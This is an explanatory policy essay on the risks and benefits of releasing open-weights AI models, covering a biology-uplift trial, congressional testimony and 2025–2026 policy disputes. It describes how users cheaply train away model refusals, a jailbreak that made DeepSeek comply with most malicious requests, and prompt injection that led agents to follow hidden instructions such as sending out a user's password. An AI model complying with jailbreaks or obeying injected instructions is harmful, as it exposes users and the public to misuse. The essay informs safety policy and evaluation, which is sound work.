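*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether language models help novices do practical biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 participants attempted laboratory tasks that together represented the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use language models, while the control group had only the internet. The researchers published their plan for the trial in advance, so they could not choose a favourable measure afterwards.

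| Measure | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no significant difference to the main result. About nine people out of 153 completed the sequence, and the internet-only group did slightly better. The group with language models succeeded more often at four of five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Its members also seemed more likely to get through intermediate steps.

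Hong and colleagues combined the data and estimated that a novice with a language model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which means the models could do anything from reducing a novice's chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

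This is the most direct evidence on Amodei's forecast, because the trial took place two years after he testified. AI systems of that time did not fill in every missing piece for most novices, or far more than one participant in twenty would have finished. But the trial covers only the beginning of the period he named, and models released in 2026 are more capable. The participants were also novices, so the result does not show how much a model might help a trained biologist or a well-funded group.

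In May 2025, Amodei's company, Anthropic, placed stricter protections on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological and other mass-casualty weapons. Anthropic did not claim to have shown that the model could do this. The decision shows that the company took the forecast seriously, but it does not independently confirm that the forecast came true.

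The evidence partly supports the forecast. Models became much better at biology, and developers began to treat the danger as a practical problem. Amodei also described AI supplying all the missing steps to many more people, but that outcome did not appear in the one laboratory trial from the start of the period.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Amodei predicted what the most capable AI systems would be able to do, and in 2023 those systems were closed. Whether his forecast applies to open-weights models depends on how quickly they catch up.

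In 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weights models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Özcan and colleagues reported that Epoch AI expected the gap to close rapidly, and that the evidence from models released since then was mixed. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching the leading closed models, while Meta's Llama 4 fell short of expectations.

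Later estimates were smaller. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months, using an index that combines many tests of ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), published that December, gave a range of four to eight months.

Adding these estimated gaps to Amodei's forecast gives rough dates for open models. If closed models had reached the dangerous level between July 2025 and July 2026, open models would follow between December 2025 and December 2026 with a 5-month gap, or between May 2027 and May 2028 with a 22-month gap. The laboratory trial is a reason to move the starting dates later, and the newer estimates are a reason to shorten the gap.

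How far open models lag in general is only a guide to how far they lag in dangerous abilities. A developer might filter biology out of its training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and its model would lag much further behind in biology than in programming. Another might train an open model specifically on biology and produce the opposite result. An average can also hide one unusually strong release, which matters because an attacker needs only one suitable model.

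An open model that matches a closed one may give people no new capability, but it may still add significant marginal risk, because it lacks the monitoring, filters and account bans that limited their use of the closed one. If the open model is much less capable, the loss of safeguards matters less, because the model is less able to help with dangerous tasks.

The gap does give governments and developers some warning, because they can study what people do with a closed model and strengthen their defences before an equally capable model becomes available to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reserves the strictest testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, since governments and developers would have had no such warning. A three-month gap would leave little time for a change such as a new vaccine programme, though a software company might be able to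 fix a security flaw.

### Harms with stronger evidence

The clearest evidence of marginal risk concerns sexual images of real people made without their consent. Blumenthal cited no source for his Stable Diffusion example, but Kapoor and colleagues found several documented incidents and concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk.

People had made such images long before open image generators, using Photoshop and later face-swapping software. One automated service on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. Open generators added to this existing risk. Someone could fine-tune a generator to depict a particular person and share the altered model, which other people could then use without the skill that Photoshop required.

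The comparison with closed models also counts against open release here, since a company can reliably block requests for such pictures only on a generator it hosts. Success is also much easier to recognise than in biology. The harm comes from the image itself and its distribution, so nobody needs a laboratory trial to tell whether the output works.

Open image generators have also made sexual images of children a more serious problem. Existing laws prohibit this material, but the added danger comes partly from the amount produced with AI, which Kapoor and colleagues warned could overwhelm the police and other investigators.

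The evidence was weaker for several other uses that senators mentioned. Kapoor and colleagues found that the studies they examined on phishing and disinformation did not fully establish what open models added. Klobuchar had asked the July witnesses about scammers who imitate a grandchild's voice to get money, which is a real threat. But a case of voice fraud supports restrictions on open weights only if the scammer used a downloadable model and would have found other tools harder to use.

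Defences against sexual images have to begin after a model is released, because many image generators can run on an ordinary laptop or phone. Websites can remove models adapted to make these images, and social media companies can take down the images. Kapoor and colleagues thought these measures were worthwhile but expected people to move to anonymous or encrypted services.

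## How defenders of open release answered

Two prominent advocates of open release testified to Congress in 2023. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, appeared before the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on 22 June, a month before Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified in the Senate. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, appeared before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on 19 September, two months after Meta released Llama 2.

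Both men had an interest in the outcome. Delangue's company ran the leading website for sharing open models, and LeCun worked for Meta, whose models had started the argument. LeCun wrote that his own work there did not involve developing products or policies, and he told senators several times that a question was outside his expertise.

The records of the two hearings differ in quality. Hendrix published a quick transcript of the House hearing and advised readers to check the video for exact wording. He dated the hearing 22 July but posted the transcript on 25 June. LeCun's prepared statement and the official transcript of his hearing are in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The same volume includes Meta's written response to the committee's questions for the record, dated 12 January 2024, almost four months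 after LeCun spoke.

The defenders gave five main answers, which meet different premises of the case for restricting release.

| Answer | Who gave it | Premise it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders find and repair a model's faults | Delangue and LeCun | That released models add serious danger |
| Current models are far from human intelligence | LeCun | That released models add serious danger |
| Developers test models before release | LeCun | That released models add serious danger |
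| Access spreads benefits and limits the power of a few companies | Delangue and LeCun | That rules on release would do more good than harm |
| Some models should stay closed | LeCun and Meta | That rules are necessary, if developers can choose well themselves |

In these answers, defenders of open release do not dispute that released weights cannot be recalled, or that people can cheaply train away a model's refusals. Someone could accept both claims and still favour open release.

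### Outside scrutiny

LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, argued that open release lets more people test a model and find its vulnerabilities, which an open community can fix in public. As precedent, he noted that academics and corporate laboratories shared most of their code in the 1950s and 1960s, and that the internet and cloud computing now run on open-source programs such as Linux and Apache. He told the committee's chairman, Mark Warner, that open platforms had won on the internet because they were safer, more secure and easier to customise.

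Delangue made a similar argument but put more emphasis on who checks the models. He said that openness let universities, charities and policymakers act as a counterweight to large companies, and that people who examined a shared model could report biases its builders had missed. He described Hugging Face's approach as "ethical openness", which combined documentation for each model, staged releases and community moderation.

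Critics of Meta accepted part of this. Blumenthal and Hawley had called the argument compelling in their letter (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*). Warner said users had got past ChatGPT's guardrails with very little effort. He counted this as a reason for openness, since a greater number of friendly hackers would test an open model.

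Rumman Chowdhury, a Harvard researcher who had led a team at Twitter, gave the best example of outside scrutiny at either hearing. Her team invited the public to look for bias in the program that cropped photographs on the site. Outsiders discovered that adding a single dot to a picture could change the crop, and that the program tended to crop out people wearing camouflage. She said her own highly qualified team would not have thought of these tests.

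Her example supports the claim that outsiders find faults. But Twitter ran the program on its own site, so unlike the publisher of a downloadable model, it could correct a fault for every user at once.

### Why a patch works for software

The comparison with open-source software is the defenders' strongest answer on safety, and its strength depends on what happens after somebody finds a flaw.

Suppose a researcher finds a weakness in an open-source web server, the software that delivers pages to visitors. She reports it to the volunteers who maintain the program, and they publish a corrected version. Every company that uses the program has a reason to install the new version, because the weakness exposes it to outside attackers. Some companies are slow to install it, but each one that does reduces the number of targets available to those attackers.

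When a model is misused, the attacker is the person running the software. If Meta published a version of Llama 2-Chat with stronger refusals, a scammer who had already trained the refusals out of his copy would have no reason to switch, because his copy would work as well as before. The people at risk are those who receive his emails, and they can't choose which version he uses.

The comparison therefore holds for faults that users want fixed. A bank doesn't want a model that invents facts, and an employer may face a lawsuit over one that discriminates. When outsiders find such faults, the developer can publish a better version and responsible users will adopt it. Bias, which Delangue mentioned repeatedly, is often a fault of this kind. A missing refusal is a fault from the public's point of view, but the person who removed it altered the model specifically to get rid of it.

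Repairing a model is also harder than repairing ordinary software. A programmer can change a faulty line of code and see exactly what has changed, but a developer usually repairs a model by training it further, which may damage something else. For example, the tamper-resistant model that Qi and colleagues retested had lost most of its ability to solve school mathematics problems.

Publicizing a software flaw also alerts attackers, but users can protect themselves by installing the patch. If a better way to remove refusals becomes public, anyone with a copy of the model can use it, and nothing the developer publishes can prevent that. For this reason, two of the research teams that removed Llama 2-Chat's refusals in 2023 withheld details of their methods.

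### Research that needs the weights

Defenders could give a better reply than LeCun did by arguing that outsiders cannot study removable safeguards without access to model weights. Delangue came close to this argument when he told the House committee that some safety work, such as research on watermarking, was possible only with open models and open data.

The experiments on safety training support him. Researchers could measure how easily Llama 2-Chat's refusals could be removed, and could build and retest defences such as TAR, because they could alter the models' weights. If every capable model had been closed, Congress would have had to rely much more on companies' own accounts of how durable their safeguards were.

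This is a strong argument for giving researchers the weights of some reasonably capable models, but a weaker one for publishing the weights of every new model. Much of the research used models that were much less capable than the best of their time, and O'Brien and colleagues trained their own.

There are also ways to give researchers access without giving it to everybody. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who testified beside LeCun, described a proposal by his former colleague Toby Shevlane. Under it, a company would let outside researchers study checkpoints, copies of a model saved at successive stages of training, to watch its abilities develop. Chowdhury was helping to organise an event at which thousands of people would try to provoke harmful answers from open and closed models. She also wanted the United States to match an arrangement announced by the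 British government, under which OpenAI and Google DeepMind would allow access to their models.

These alternatives have drawbacks. An event where people type prompts can reveal jailbreaks, but it can't show what happens when somebody retrains the weights. Researchers could retrain them on the company's servers, but the company would decide who studied its product and could end the arrangement after an embarrassing result. Sending weights to selected researchers avoids this problem, but Meta tried that with the first LLaMA and the files leaked within about a week.

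The remaining disagreement is about how much independent research would be lost if new models stayed closed, and whether that loss would be worse than the misuse that keeping them closed would prevent. Neither hearing produced evidence on this.

### Benefits and concentrated power

LeCun wrote that open models give businesses and researchers tools they would struggle to build themselves. He thought one open model could become a shared standard for an industry, as happened with the internet, so that dozens of companies would not each have to build their own.

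Delangue said that 15,000 organisations built AI features on his company's platform, and that users had shared more than 200,000 models there, 5,000 of them in the previous week. Some of the users were small firms outside the technology industry. Marble cutters used AI to identify materials, and print shops used it to make pictures for T-shirts and phone covers. He said many of the models were small and specialised, such as one that recognised speech from lip movements.

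These examples show that open release has benefits, but most of them don't require a powerful general-purpose chatbot. A restriction on the largest language models would not affect a lip-reading program. The benefits lost under a rule depend heavily on which models it covers.

Shahin Farshchi, an investor whose firm had led Hugging Face's latest funding round, described a privacy benefit that requires access to the weights. MosaicML, another company his firm had backed, gave customers the complete model instead of access through a programming interface, so they could run it privately without sending their data to anyone else. That matters to a hospital or a law firm, for example, which would otherwise have to rely on a hosted service provider's promise to keep its data private.

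Farshchi also warned about the power of the largest companies. He said that training the most advanced models cost more than $100 million, and that Google and Microsoft were investing in AI start-ups on condition that the start-ups spend the money on the investor's computing services. He compared the possible result to Standard Oil, which dominated American oil refining in the late nineteenth century.

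LeCun took this argument further in an exchange with Ossoff. He imagined that in perhaps a decade or two, an AI assistant would handle all of a person's dealings with the digital world. Such systems would become the repository of all human knowledge, and he thought it "too dangerous" for them to be proprietary. They would have to learn from people of every language and culture, as Wikipedia does, and no single company could manage that.

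Defenders argued that control of AI by three or four companies would be worse than criminals misusing open models. This may be their most important argument because it doesn't depend on open models being harmless.

LeCun's argument is about a future when models will be far more capable, and so was Amodei's warning about biological weapons. As people depend more on AI, it will matter more who controls it, but an altered copy of a more capable model might also give an attacker more help. LeCun told the senators about the danger over control without saying how he would weigh it against the danger from altered copies. His argument also supports keeping some good models open, but that is not a reason to publish any particular model.

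### The limits of current models

LeCun wrote in his prepared statement that even the most powerful AI systems of 2023 were far from matching human intelligence. He wrote that a child can easily learn to clear a dinner table and fill a dishwasher, but nobody had built a household robot that could do it. A language model's fluency makes it seem more intelligent than it is.

Under questioning, he told Warner that language models could not reason or plan. They could retrieve a plan from their training data and adapt it to a new situation, but he considered that closer to memory than to planning. He also thought the models were too unreliable for military use. He expected systems that could plan within set limits to arrive "over the next decade, probably", and said they would be easier to control.

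Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the third witness, disagreed. He said that much of military planning was finding and discussing knowledge, so existing language models could already help with some critical tasks.

The same is true of harmful tasks. A model can write thousands of fraudulent emails without being able to plan, and an image generator doesn't need general intelligence to make a sexual picture of a real person. Warner was most worried about elections and financial markets, where he thought AI would let people use familiar kinds of deception on a far larger scale. LeCun's comparison with human intelligence is more relevant to the fear that an AI system might act dangerously on its own, which is a separate issue from users removing safeguards.

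LeCun's answer was also limited to the models of September 2023, and he and Amodei mostly agreed about those. They disagreed about how soon the danger would grow, and an assessment of Llama 2 can't settle whether a developer should release a much stronger model.

LeCun also argued that the danger was small, saying that open language models had existed for three years and "the harm has not materialized so far". That was reasonable evidence about those models, but they were weaker than the ones that followed.

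He also argued that defenders have the advantage because the people using AI for good would be far more numerous, better educated and better resourced than those using it for harm. Meta already used AI to find and remove terrorist propaganda and other prohibited material. This works well where a company like Meta can screen what an attacker sends to the public. It does less to protect someone from a fraudulent phone call, and removing harmful posts doesn't prevent a model from helping someone in a laboratory.

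### Testing before release

Senator Martin Heinrich asked most directly whether Meta's trust and safety team, or any other developer's, could understand a system's risks well enough to decide whether making it open was a good idea.

LeCun answered that the first LLaMA was not open source. He said Meta had banned commercial use, vetted the people who could download the model, and reserved it for researchers and academics. He described these restrictions as a way to test what people might use the model for.

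LeCun did not mention the leak, and Heinrich did not ask about it. LeCun described Meta's intentions accurately, but a senator who knew nothing else about LLaMA would have concluded that only approved researchers had it, when copies had been freely available online for six months.

LeCun then listed the precautions for Llama 2:

- Meta had removed the most controversial and toxic material from the training data.
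- A group separate from the model's designers had spent thousands of hours trying to make it produce dangerous or toxic answers.
- Meta had given friendly hackers limited access at DEF CON, a computer security conference.
- It had fine-tuned the models "so that whatever was bad was fixed".
- It had offered rewards to people who reported weaknesses.

The claim about training data is hard to reconcile with Meta's technical paper. Touvron and colleagues wrote that they had excluded certain sites containing a lot of personal information but had done no additional filtering, partly because a model that has seen hateful language is better at recognising it. DEF CON took place in August 2023, after Meta released Llama 2 to the public, so its results could not have influenced the decision to release it.

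The months of red-teaming made it less likely that an ordinary user would get a harmful answer from Llama 2-Chat by accident or with a simple trick. But LeCun did not describe any test of what the model could do once someone had removed its refusals. OpenAI later ran such a test on gpt-oss.

More broadly, Warner doubted that companies alone should weigh the risks of a release against the benefits. If Facebook's founders had tested their first product the way LeCun described, he said, they would have found that it brought people together, but would probably have missed its effects on mental health and its usefulness to Russian propagandists. LeCun agreed that regulation was appropriate for products on the market, such as a driving aid or a system for reading medical scans. He didn't say whether anybody outside Meta should review a general-purpose model before its release, and Warner took him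 to mean that the decision should stay with the companies.

### What the defenders said about altered models

LeCun's prepared statement contains nothing about fine-tuning or the removal of safeguards. He mentioned fine-tuning twice in his oral testimony. He told Heinrich that Meta had used it to fix whatever was bad in Llama 2 and, in reply to Senator Jerry Moran, predicted that companies would build products on open models and fine-tune them for uses in government, education and industry.

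In his reply to Moran, he described the main attraction of an open model, which is that people can change it. He had told Warner that the systems released so far were not especially useful until somebody customised them. But the kind of training used to customise a model can also remove its refusals.

No senator asked LeCun whether users could remove Llama 2's safeguards. Warner came closest when he asked how a company could give everybody access and still keep some guardrails in place. Before asking, he said that the director of the White House science office had said releases such as LLaMA might let people produce their own variation of a large language model for "pennies on the dollar". This was the claim about cheap retraining, repeated secondhand and without a figure. LeCun replied that AI had to be open because it would become a common platform like the internet, but he did not explain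 how to keep the guardrails in place.

Ding thought openness made sense for basic infrastructure, such as the protocols that carry internet traffic, but he was less convinced that it was right for specific, powerful models. Access through a programming interface let researchers experiment with a model while its developer could still set rules for its use.

LeCun's most relevant remark was his answer to Senator Angus King's question about labels for AI-generated pictures. He said watermarks were technically feasible, but only if the whole industry adopted a common standard and people used products that followed it. Bengio had made much the same point in July. LeCun was in effect describing a safeguard that an unwilling user can avoid, but he did not extend the point to model refusals.

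The senators had good reasons to ask. The hearing took place six days after the closed forum at which Tristan Harris reportedly told senators about Llama 2 and biological weapons. Warner and King both mentioned the forum. Ossoff was the only senator who attended both this hearing and the one in July, where Amodei had urged senators to press advocates of open release on this problem. Ossoff asked LeCun whether open release should be mandatory. LeCun said it should not be, but that nobody should regulate it "out of existence" either.

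At the House hearing, Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, recommended testing the largest models before release because a developer could not recall them afterwards. A few minutes later, Delangue said he wanted to add something about making open source safe. He argued that secrecy slowed the United States more than it slowed China. That argument concerns the drawbacks of restrictions and does not address Matheny's reason for testing.

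Delangue's opening statement included one measure relevant to recalling a released model, staged release, in which a developer first publishes a smaller or more limited version and sees how people use it before going further. This can prevent a bad decision about the next model, though each stage is as irreversible as any other release.

### Meta's replies and its changes of position

When the June 2023 letter from Blumenthal and Hawley became public, Zuckerberg declined to comment on it but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an approach based on open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. His statement to the press answered none of the senators' questions. LeCun's September reply to Heinrich, given to a different committee, dealt with how Meta vetted researchers, which Blumenthal and Hawley had also asked about. It omitted the number of people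 approved and the steps Meta took after the leak, both of which the two senators had requested.

LeCun wrote that not every model "can or should be open sourced" and that there was a role for both open and closed models, but he offered no test for deciding which to keep closed. His only distinction, in his answer to Ossoff, was between basic technology, which he said should be open, and the products that companies build on it. That distinction protects a company's commercial interests but does little to address danger, because an attacker would want the basic model.

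In comments to NTIA in March 2024, Meta (2024) acknowledged that releasing AI involves a trade-off between risk and reward, and described its approach as "not dogmatic". It also pointed out that it had openly released safeguards, including Llama Guard, a separate model that screens requests and answers. Meta claimed that these tools improve safety when developers combine them with its models. They are useful to a company building a chatbot for schoolchildren, but a person who wants harmful answers can run the model without Llama Guard.

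In July 2025 Zuckerberg was cautious about which models Meta should release, and in August 2026 he publicly defended open models. Both positions are compatible with LeCun's statement that some models should be open and others closed, because both men left Meta to decide each time rather than committing it to a fixed rule.

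## What rules would follow, and whether they would work

LeCun and Zuckerberg left each decision about release to Meta. The witnesses at the July 2023 hearing wanted the government to have a say, but emphasised different rules. Bengio proposed that companies stop publishing large models, Amodei wanted safety tests before release, and Russell suggested that developers might be held liable for harm their published models cause. All three were responding to the risk that people would misuse a model after its developer lost control of it.

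### Three remedies for one risk

Bengio told Blumenthal that governments could stop further releases because very few companies could then train such models. A rule that binds a handful of companies is fairly easy to police. By the same reasoning, the proposal stops working once many organisations, or organisations in other countries, can train comparable models.

Later in the hearing he was more selective, saying that dangerous software is a "tiny minority" of all open-source code, according to the transcript published by the Senate Judiciary Committee. He asked the government to define a dangerous system, keep the definition up to date, and ensure that somebody evaluated future releases against it. He also wanted licences for people and organisations that develop AI, with a duty to assess and reduce potential harm. Universities would need ethics boards for AI like those they have for medicine,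 because somebody with enough money could turn published research code into a dangerous system.

Amodei compared AI models to cars and aircraft, which are useful but can kill if badly designed or misused. He said new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before they reached the public, and that the testers should include outsiders and the government's national security experts. His rule would cover both closed and open models. He didn't mind whether a new or existing agency ran the tests, but he wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026.

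A safety inspector examines the aircraft that passengers will fly in, but anyone who downloads an open-weights model can change it before using it. A tester who checks only the published version therefore learns little about the version an attacker will run. A useful test would remove the safeguards and measure what the model can do without them, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss.

Amodei did not discuss altered models when he proposed the tests. He said the rules must be easy to revise, because researchers sometimes find that a test they trusted was unreliable. Blumenthal asked whether the law should also set qualifications for testers. He said Anthropic had worked with leading biosecurity specialists, while another company had basically used graduate students for the same job. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise.

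Russell also supported testing, licensing and a national agency, so the three men's proposals did not compete. But the rules they proposed take effect at different points and depend on different information.

| Rule | When it takes effect | What it depends on | Main weakness for open-weights models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop publishing large models | Before release | A definition of the models it covers | Blocks harmless releases too |
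| License developers | Before release and while the company operates | A regulator able to judge a developer's precautions | Withdrawing a licence does not bring back the weights |
| Test models before release | Before release | Tests that predict what altered copies can do | A mistaken pass is irreversible |
| Make developers liable | After harm occurs | Proof of which model contributed to the harm | Users can hide which model they ran and how they altered it |

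### The nuclear and uranium analogies

Bengio supported his argument with a question from his colleague Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning: "If nuclear bombs were software, would you allow open source of nuclear bombs?" Blumenthal thought the comparison was apt.

The expected answer to Hinton's question is no, which establishes that openness has a limit. Most defenders of open release could agree with that. LeCun himself told senators two months later that not every model should be open. The two sides disagree about which models are too dangerous to publish, and Hinton's question can't settle that because it starts from something everyone already considers too dangerous.

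A bomb is also a finished weapon, whereas the text a language model produces is at most one part of a biological attack. The analogy is closer when the output itself is harmful, as with sexual images of real people, though the scale of the harm is very different.

Nuclear controls work as well as they do partly because making bomb fuel takes scarce material and large industrial plants, which inspectors can look for. Copying a file of weights, by contrast, costs almost nothing, so nobody can count on controlling the copies after a release. That strengthens Bengio's case for caution beforehand, but it also weakens the case for a rule that only one country adopts, since a release anywhere else can supply the whole world.

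Russell changed the analogy from a finished bomb to one of its ingredients. He imagined a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, with a label advising customers not to use more than three ounces in one place. He said nobody would think the label freed the company from liability if somebody bought several pounds and made a bomb. He wanted open-source developers to start thinking about whether they should be liable for releasing things that are "ripe for misuse".

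His version fits open-weights models better. Enriched uranium has legitimate uses, and a buyer must do more work to make a weapon from it, just as a user must do some work to remove a model's refusals. The label resembles Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 2, which forbids certain uses but can't prevent them.

The comparison is weaker on how much the seller contributes to the crime. Enriched uranium is extremely hard to get, so a shop that sold it would remove one of the main obstacles to building a bomb. A model may only repeat information that the user could have found online or got from another downloadable model. A court would have to assess the model's marginal risk in the particular case, meaning how much difference that model made.

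Proving where harmful output came from would also be difficult. Russell said investigators needed a way to trace the output to the model that produced it, and then to find that model's origin. A downloaded copy may leave no record outside the user's computer, and several people may have altered the model since its release. Russell conceded that it was not completely clear where liability should lie. The candidates include the developer, the person who removed the refusals, the website that distributed the altered version and the person who used it to cause harm.

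The experiments on safety training could matter in such a case, because courts often ask whether a harm was foreseeable. In July 2023 a developer might have claimed not to know how easily people could remove refusals. That claim became much harder to believe after October, when four research groups published their results. The threat of a lawsuit might therefore persuade developers to test altered versions of their models. It offers less protection against the worst outcomes, since no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

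### Proposals in Congress and the federal report

In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a short framework for legislation that combined all these ideas except a halt to releases. An independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses. Licensed companies would have to manage risks, test their models before deployment and report harmful incidents. The framework would also make companies liable for harm their models caused, and allow both private individuals and the government to sue them.

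At the July hearing, the two senators had explained their interest in private lawsuits. Blumenthal said that agencies often become captive to the industries they regulate, and that such lawsuits are a good check on this. Hawley argued that rights mean nothing to people who can't go to court to enforce them.

The framework had no separate rule for open-weights models. A regulator could have refused to license a developer that planned to publish a dangerous one, so the framework might have prevented some releases. But its conditions suited companies that keep control of their products. A developer can repair a hosted model after an incident report, but if the model is downloadable, the report mainly helps the developer and the regulator decide what to do about the next model.

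David Evan Harris, the former Meta employee who testified in September 2024, based his proposals more directly on removable safeguards. In his January 2024 article for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, *Open-Source AI Is Uniquely Dangerous*, he called open-source models "unsecured" because users could disable their safety features. He wanted a pause on new releases until developers met certain requirements, including liability for foreseeable misuse, and registration and licensing for systems above a certain level of capability. In his testimony, he said that voluntary self-regulation was a myth and that the senators' own framework and bills already contained many of the solutions.

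The effect of such a pause depends on the conditions for ending it. If developers had to show that refusals could survive retraining, nobody could yet comply and the pause would become a ban. If they instead had to assess risks and document training data, they could comply much sooner, but users could still remove the refusals.

In a July 2024 report that President Biden had ordered the previous October, the Department of Commerce's NTIA advised against restricting the open-weights models then available. It judged the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It also gave weight to benefits such as wider research and greater competition.

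NTIA recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the capabilities and risks of open-weights models, and be ready to act if the danger grew, possibly by restricting access to future weights. NTIA thereby accepted the first premise of the case for restrictions but rejected the fourth, at least for the models of 2024.

NTIA's approach relies on closed models reaching a dangerous level of ability before open ones do, which gives governments warning. It works badly if an open model reaches that level first, or if the government takes longer to write a rule than open developers take to catch up.

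### Warner and LeCun on foreign rivals

American rules bind only people and companies within reach of American law. At the Senate Intelligence Committee's September 2023 hearing, Vice Chairman Marco Rubio asked how the country could regulate a technology that "knows no borders" and on which it has no monopoly. He also worried that an adversary that accepted no limits might gain a military advantage. Senator James Lankford pointed out that Congress could not tell the United Arab Emirates to watermark the output of an open model developed there.

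Warner called American companies' release of weights and code for highly capable models "a boost to foreign governments", as well as to start-ups, university researchers and hobbyists. He expected those governments to adapt the models for military and intelligence purposes. His concern was a reason to want restrictions, although Rubio had given a reason to doubt that they would work.

LeCun replied that the free exchange of papers, code and trained models had made the United States a leader in science and technology. He said open release would let American researchers and companies improve AI faster than their rivals. He added that if the most widely used models came from the United States and other democracies, they would reflect those countries' values.

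Warner and LeCun could both have been right, because a published model may help a foreign army and still help American companies more. Policymakers who want to keep the United States ahead have to weigh one gain against the other, and neither man estimated the size of either.

Jeffrey Ding argued that a country's power depends less on inventing a technology than on spreading it through the economy, and that China was much worse at this than the United States. By his count, 159 American universities met a basic standard for training AI engineers, compared with 29 Chinese ones. LeCun welcomed this argument because open models help a technology spread, but they also help it spread in China. If Chinese companies had trouble putting AI to use, a free model they could adapt to their own needs might have given them help they lacked.

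Ding noted that Chinese developers could not use ChatGPT because OpenAI controlled access to it. Meta had less control over Llama 2. When Lankford asked about the Chinese company Alibaba, LeCun said that Meta did not operate in China, but that Alibaba had installed Llama 2 and was offering it through its cloud services outside China. This supports Warner's point that foreign organisations would benefit, although selling a cloud service is very different from the military uses he feared.

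Ding generally advised the United States to "run faster" and accept that some knowledge would leak. He cited satellites, on which the government had relaxed export controls after finding that Chinese companies could buy parts from Europe. Lankford objected that satellites were a developed technology by then, whereas AI was still at an early stage, when a leak could end the US lead. His objection applies more strongly to a new method or an unusually capable model than to a model that foreign developers can already match.

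### What the government measured in DeepSeek

When DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025, senators had a real example of a strong open model from a country that Congress could not regulate. A subcommittee of the House science committee held a hearing about the company on 8 April.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published the government's own evaluation of DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025, too late for witnesses at that hearing to cite. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models were less capable, especially at software engineering and cybersecurity tasks.

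When the evaluators used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. They also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Attackers can hide instructions in the material an agent reads, for example telling it to send out a user's password. Agents based on DeepSeek's model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on the American models.

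The jailbreak result shows that DeepSeek's safeguards, as published, were easier to get around, but not how well either country's safeguards survive retraining. *Illusory Safety* is more relevant to that question, because Murphy and colleagues removed guardrails from both DeepSeek-R1 and American models.

The result on hidden instructions matters more for ordinary businesses. The user is the victim of that kind of attack, so a company has good reason to choose a model that resists it. CAISI therefore gave American companies useful grounds for caution about DeepSeek.

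### The 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, an open-weights model that rivalled the best American systems. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models to prevent a crippling cybersecurity incident and protect the American lead (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). It had also weighed sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

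Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported 25 initial signers, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. The list later grew to include Meta, Google, OpenAI and Hugging Face. The signers almost entirely conceded the first premise of the case for restrictions, writing that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

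They still opposed prohibition, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need comparable models to detect attacks and practise responding to them. They also argued that closed models have their own risks, since a few providers become single points of failure and outsiders may not notice when a closed model goes wrong. They asked the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

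The signers wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This standard makes sense for fraud or abusive images, where each case gives authorities evidence that can help prevent others. But it fits badly with the signers' own admission that nobody can take back released weights. If a harm is first demonstrated by a successful biological attack, the model used will already be widely available.

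Many signers also stood to gain. Forlini pointed out that Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models, and that companies building services on other firms' models benefit from cheaper ones. OpenAI, which sells closed models, may have worried that the government would decide which models companies could offer. These interests explain why competitors signed the same letter, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

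Anthropic, which might have gained from a ban on cheaper competitors, did not sign. On 27 July it published a reply by Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weights models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop misuse, because law-abiding American businesses are not the ones likely to launch cyberattacks or biological attacks.

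Amodei's point is a strong argument against using that kind of ban to address removable safeguards, because the ban would restrict the users least likely to remove them and leave the weights available to everyone else. The ban might still protect companies from a model that follows hidden instructions, but a rule aimed at poorly secured products could do that without excluding every open model from one country.

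He proposed three measures instead:

- Stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
- Act against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Distillation takes less computing power than training from scratch, so it helps Chinese companies make up for a shortage of chips.
- Require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for dangers in cybersecurity and biology and for signs that a model might act against its users' intentions.

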